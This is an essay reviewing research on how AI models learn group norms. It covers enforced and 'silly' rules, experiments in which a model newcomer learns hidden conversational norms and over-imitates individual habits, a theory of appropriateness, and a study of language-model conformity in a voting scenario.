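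### Rules that a group enforces

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues treat norms as rules that a group enforces. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) presents a model in which a rule divides the possible actions into violations and everything else. A group in this model consists of people who share a set of rules and rely on each other to punish violations. Courts punish some violations, but ordinary people punish many more through criticism and exclusion. The written rules may differ from the ones a group enforces, so a newcomer has to notice which actions the group punishes.

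An enforced rule is usually also an injunctive norm, because people mostly punish what they disapprove of. The two can differ under pluralistic ignorance, when members of a group punish an act that few of them mind. Someone who learned only from the punishments would learn the rule but misjudge what most members privately think.

### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, from "silly rules", such as dress codes, which do not directly benefit anyone else when obeyed. People may care deeply about following a rule that is silly in this sense.

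The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, keep the arrows warm, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that watched them to learn arrow-making might reasonably leave out the steps that don't help an arrow fly. But one man in the village made his arrows differently, with bright feathers and a length of 2.3 metres instead of the usual 1.4 to 1.7. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village. Their reaction is better evidence of a rule than the fact that everyone else made similar arrows.

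Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also offer an explanation of why groups have such rules. In their model, a member benefits from belonging to the group only if enough of the others punish violations, but nobody knows how many do. Each interaction reveals whether one bystander is a punisher. A member who starts with the numbers α and β, and adds 1 to α for every punisher and 1 to β for every non-punisher, estimates the share of punishers as

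α / (α + β)

Suppose α and β both start at 1 and 80% of bystanders are punishers. After five interactions, four of them with punishers, the estimate is 5/7, or 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If silly rules add another 95 interactions in the same period, and 80 of the 100 bystanders are punishers, the estimate is 81/102, or 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Silly rules therefore help members learn whether the group would protect them when it matters.

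In simulations of groups of 100, those with many silly rules that were easy to uphold were better at surviving an unfounded loss of confidence in enforcement. They also broke up faster when punishers had really become scarce. When the rules were hard to uphold, groups with many of them collapsed. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to programs that learn by trial and error.

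If this account is right, a learner can't identify a group's norms by asking which behaviours are useful.

### A newcomer among strangers

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield (2026), used silly rules to test what they call normative competence, the ability to learn from interaction which norms a group enforces. A model that speaks politely to strangers may have learned to do so in pretraining, so the researchers needed norms that no model would already know. They assembled 48, of which 38 are simple requirements for a piece of writing, such as including a musical note, ending with a farewell or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten use invented words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore".

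The community consisted of two copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, that always followed the norm. The newcomer was Gemma 3, a small Google model with 4 billion parameters. All three answered difficult multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers over three rounds of discussion. If the newcomer's latest message followed the norm, the members shared their reasoning with it. Otherwise, they replied "No response." The newcomer had an incentive to learn the norm, because the members' reasoning made its answers more accurate. Over 50 questions, it mostly watched at first and gradually participated more.

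In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3, lower than when the members shared their reasoning unconditionally. It also rarely followed the norm, and using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, made little difference.

The newcomer's instructions may explain part of this failure. They told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage, but did not mention that the group might have a rule. A person met with the same silence might also try a friendlier tone or a better argument before thinking of a musical note.

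Wynn and colleagues then added what they call normative modules, which edit the newcomer's draft before it is sent. A separate language model runs each module.

| Module | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Members' conversations | Rewrites the draft to match them, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Members' conversations | States the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to follow it |
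| Theory of Mind | Messages from members and the newcomer | Estimates what each member believes the norm is and whether that member is enforcing it, then states a rule and edits the draft |
| Contrastive | Members' conversations, and newcomer messages that met with silence | Looks for what the accepted messages have and the refused ones lack, checks its rule for counterexamples, then edits the draft |

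The modules improved norm-following considerably, though unevenly. Direct Edit was the most reliable, with an average rate of 0.61. The choice of model mattered as much as the method. Across the modules, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters averaged 0.69, compared with 0.36 for Qwen3 8B and 0.35 for GPT-5 nano. Models most often followed norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase (0.61), and least often those that required using a word an exact number of times (0.17). These averages are approximate because the paper's appendix sometimes gives two different rates for the same norm, such as 0.79 and 0.55 for including a tick.

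Some failures may come from the modules' instructions rather than from an inability to learn. The Contrastive module's editing prompt required plain text with "no special characters", but 16 of the 48 norms call for a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind module had instructions to ignore differences in length, though several norms concern length. But both modules' prompts also helped by mentioning tokens, symbols and formatting as things to look for, which a newcomer to a real community would have to work out alone.

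### Copying what nobody requires

In the next experiment, individual members also had habits that the group did not enforce. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one member liked to add a star and another liked to use the word "side". A newcomer that understood the norm would adopt the lightning bolt and could ignore the members' individual habits.

The modules instead tended to copy the habits as well. Those that followed the norm more often also copied the habits more often, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The rules that the modules wrote down also treated habits as requirements. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the norm, a lightning bolt, but also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the norm was a star, but the Contrastive module concluded that every response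 must contain "velmish". Wynn and colleagues call this an attribution failure, meaning that the models could not tell which behaviour the sanctions depended on.

This is the most direct test so far of whether models can distinguish what people happen to do from what a group requires. Some of the copying is unsurprising, because the Direct Edit module was prompted to make the message consistent with the patterns in the conversations, and the Infer + Edit module was given only conversations among members who already followed the norm, which contained no sanctions. The two modules that compared accepted and refused messages are a fairer test. They copied somewhat less than Infer + Edit, which suggests that evidence about sanctions helped a little.

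The measure also exaggerates copying relative to norm following. Wynn and colleagues counted a message as over-imitation if it contained *any* of the habits. A module that picked up each marker independently half of the time would follow the norm in 50% of its messages but copy at least one of three habits in 87.5%. It would appear to prefer the habits to the norm even though it treated them all alike. It would still have failed to distinguish the norm from the habits.

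Successful messages do little to correct the mistake. As a simplified case, suppose a newcomer knows the group requires a lightning bolt, a star or both.

| Message contains | Reply | Rules that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning bolt and star | Reasoning shared | Lightning bolt, star, or both |
| Star only | "No response." | Lightning bolt, or both |
| Lightning bolt only | Reasoning shared | Lightning bolt |

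A newcomer that always includes both symbols gets an answer every time and never learns that the star is unnecessary. To learn this, it has to leave the star out once and see what happens, or notice a member doing so without losing the others' cooperation. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether a response would still have drawn a sanction if a particular behaviour had been absent.

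Silence makes the norm harder to learn because it doesn't show what was wrong. A rebuke such as "you forgot the lightning bolt" would identify the mistake immediately, but Wynn and colleagues deliberately excluded such hints because following them would only test obedience to instructions. They also point out that people often sanction each other through silence or avoidance. But people also have other signals, such as frowns, gossip and seeing someone else corrected. The members in this experiment always complied, so the newcomer could learn about punishment only from its own mistakes.

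Every member followed the norm, whereas each habit belonged to one individual, so a newcomer could have learned the norm more simply, without sanctions, by keeping only what all the members did. The models therefore missed a difference that either frequency or sanctions could have revealed. Because the experiment did not test a common practice against a rarer but enforced one, their errors do not show that they give frequency more weight than approval.

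### When copying is expensive

Adding a star takes almost no effort, while leaving out something the group requires means losing its help. If exclusion is 20 times as bad as having to add the star, it makes sense to add it whenever the chance that it is required exceeds 5%. It can therefore be sensible for a cautious newcomer to copy everything, and a better test needs habits that take much more effort to copy.

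Wynn and colleagues ran such a test by limiting the newcomer's responses to 200 words and giving the members long-winded habits. Some members opened their responses with a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, or set out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and the module were told about the limit. A newcomer that copied a sonnet would have few words left for its answer.

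Nearly all the modules became much worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. Gemma 4, which had been the best at learning norms, lost more than half of its score on each. The losses were largest for the modules that had copied most in the previous experiment, so Wynn and colleagues conclude that the modules kept copying even though it lowered their scores.

That conclusion is plausible, but the falling scores support it only indirectly. A short marker may be harder to spot in a conversation full of sonnets and timelines, so the modules could have followed the norm less because they had not found it. Testing the same habits without a word limit would separate the two explanations. Several of the habits, including bullet points and numbered steps, are also common ways to format an answer, so a model might use them without copying anyone.

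Wynn and colleagues compare these results with research on over-imitation, children's tendency to copy unnecessary actions from adults. According to the studies they cite, children often do this because they infer that an odd action must be the proper way to do things. Children are also selective about what they copy. In a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a material cost. On this reading, over-imitation in children can be a sign of learning norms, while the models' copying seems to depend on how well they reproduce patterns.

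The comparison is only suggestive because no children or adults took part in the community experiment. People can see who is performing an action and often why, while the Theory of Mind module received the members' messages without their names, which made a personal habit harder to recognise. It is unknown how well a person would do if given 50 questions, a hidden rule about punctuation and no explanation for the silence.

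All the norms concerned the form of a message, and none concerned lying, sharing or privacy. The detailed results also come from models much weaker than today's strongest. Gemma 4 did better than the two smaller models, which suggests that better models would learn the norm itself more often. It is unclear whether they would also copy less. In this experiment, more success at learning the norm went with more copying.

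### What does a person such as I do?

Another group of researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, agrees that sanctions create norms but has a different account of how people learn them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people decide what to do in much the way a language model continues a text. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a "society-first" theory. It starts with individuals who have already absorbed a culture, whereas most rational-choice theories start with individuals who have preferences and explain society from their choices.

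On this theory, a person in a familiar setting acts as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The answer is whatever best completes the pattern, given the situation, the person's memories and the habits from their upbringing. In the 2026 paper's example, Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. She likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. She doesn't need to calculate how much she would enjoy each fruit or how annoyed Bob would be.

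Sanctions add context that changes which continuation is most likely. Suppose a hungry passenger would eat on the bus with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise wait. After hearing the driver rebuke somebody else for eating, the passenger might eat with a probability of only 0.2, even though nobody has rewarded or punished this passenger. Leibo and colleagues argue that much sanctioning works this way. For example, when someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns what people expect of a prime minister, even though the prime minister never hears the criticism.

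The theory's greatest strength as an account of language models is that it explains how they could learn norms merely by reading. Text is full of descriptions of people being sanctioned, from gossip to court reports, and a system that learns to continue such text learns which acts attract sanctions. The 2024 paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray mobile phones. AI safety researchers once expected such common-sense limits to be very hard to specify. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned that a phone is more likely to have an owner, and that one can simply tell it to behave as a human caretaker would.

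The theory also explains arbitrary norms, since people can continue a pattern that is not useful. The 2026 paper cites a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. The bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in their designs, and mostly justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or what the elders had taught them. An apprentice who copied only the steps with an obvious purpose might make a worse bow, and an Awá apprentice who did the same would break the rules.

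Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory can explain everything that rational-choice theories explain, and more simply. A rational-choice theory assumes that people maximise something and has to specify what they value, whereas theirs assumes only pattern completion. But its explanations depend heavily on the learned patterns, and a network that has absorbed a whole culture contains a vast number of assumptions, even if a single mechanism uses them all. If children copy a pointless action, the theory can attribute it to precedent, and if they stop when copying takes more effort, it can attribute that to a learned pattern about not wasting effort. The theory makes a firm prediction only when somebody specifies in advance which patterns a learner has absorbed.

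### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts define a norm in nearly the same way. Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A convention is a pattern that people repeat because of precedent, so a shared habit without sanctions is a convention but not a norm. Leibo and colleagues count Hadfield's earlier work among the rational-choice theories, and disagree with it mainly about what happens inside the learner.

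Under their definition, a learner that is sensitive to convention becomes steadily more likely to choose an action as more of the examples in memory show it. A learner with normative competence in Wynn and colleagues' sense would adopt the action only if the group sanctions members for not taking it, and this difference can be tested.

| What the newcomer sees | A learner that tracks enforcement | A learner that completes patterns |
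|---|---|---|
| A common habit that nobody enforces | Ignores it, at least if it is costly | Copies it, more often the more common it is |
| A rule that members often break and others then punish | Follows it | Follows it only if the punishments outweigh the many examples of breaking it |
| A rule that everyone follows and enforces | Follows it | Follows it |

The copying in Wynn and colleagues' experiment fits the last column better. This does not refute Hadfield's view, which concerns what norms are and what a learner would need to do, not whether current models can do it. It does count against a hopeful reading of the society-first theory. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its existing norms by observing sanctions, but the newcomer with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to do so.

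Leibo and colleagues could reply that the test left out much of what their theory relies on. They hold that people must learn which responses count as sanctions, and a bare "No response." might suggest a technical fault. Their theory also describes people who already know a culture, and no culture requires "plok" in place of "therefore". The reply is reasonable, but if it is right, a model may do well with familiar norms and familiar signs of disapproval, yet badly with a community whose rules are new to it.

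The middle row of the table would be the most informative to test, because there the frequent behaviour and the required one differ. Some members could leave out the lightning bolt half of the time, and the others would respond with silence whenever they did. Everyone would also use a star, but nobody would mind if it was left out. A newcomer that adopted the lightning bolt and dropped the star would have learned from the sanctions. This design would also let the newcomer learn from seeing other members punished.

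### Voting for a banana

Models respond to possible disapproval when a prompt describes it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) built on a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955. Conformity is informational when people go along with others because the others may know better, and normative when they do so to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. The first resembles the influence of a descriptive norm and the second that of an injunctive norm.

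In the main scenario, a model took part in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and stated that everyone it had asked preferred the other. The researchers chose a question without a correct answer so that the others' opinions would carry little information. They measured how often the model voted against its private preference, with 120 runs for each condition, and averaged the results for the two fruits.

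| Sentence that the researchers varied | Models that conformed more (of 6) |
|---|---|
| The ballot is public, not secret | 4 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 |
| The model will work with the same people again | 4 |
| The others have seen the room's wall colour and lighting | 5 |

The first three sentences raise the social stakes, and the fourth makes the other group members better informed. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but conformed much more when its vote would count in a review. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did not respond to any of the four sentences. The 70B version conformed every time when the ballot was public, so the researchers could not measure any further increase from working together again.

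The experiment separates the two motives more cleanly than most because only one sentence changes between conditions. The 120 runs provide less evidence than 120 independent runs would, because three of the models ran at temperature zero and would have given nearly the same answer every time. The scenario is also so simple that a model may identify it as a story about peer pressure and continue it accordingly.

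Bito and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of influence changed the larger Llama model's internal activations. The changes pointed in different directions up to about layer 25 and became similar in the last five layers, where the model prepares its answer. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal mechanisms. But one pair of prompts differed in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about wall colours, so the difference in subject alone might have produced different activation changes.

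The behaviour fits the society-first theory well. The models had no careers to protect and would never meet these colleagues again, so they had nothing to lose from a performance review. But mentioning the review could change the most likely answer to what an employee in that meeting would do. Post-training could also explain the behaviour, because ratings may reward agreeable answers. All six models had been post-trained, and comparing them with their base versions would show whether the response to social pressure existed before post-training.
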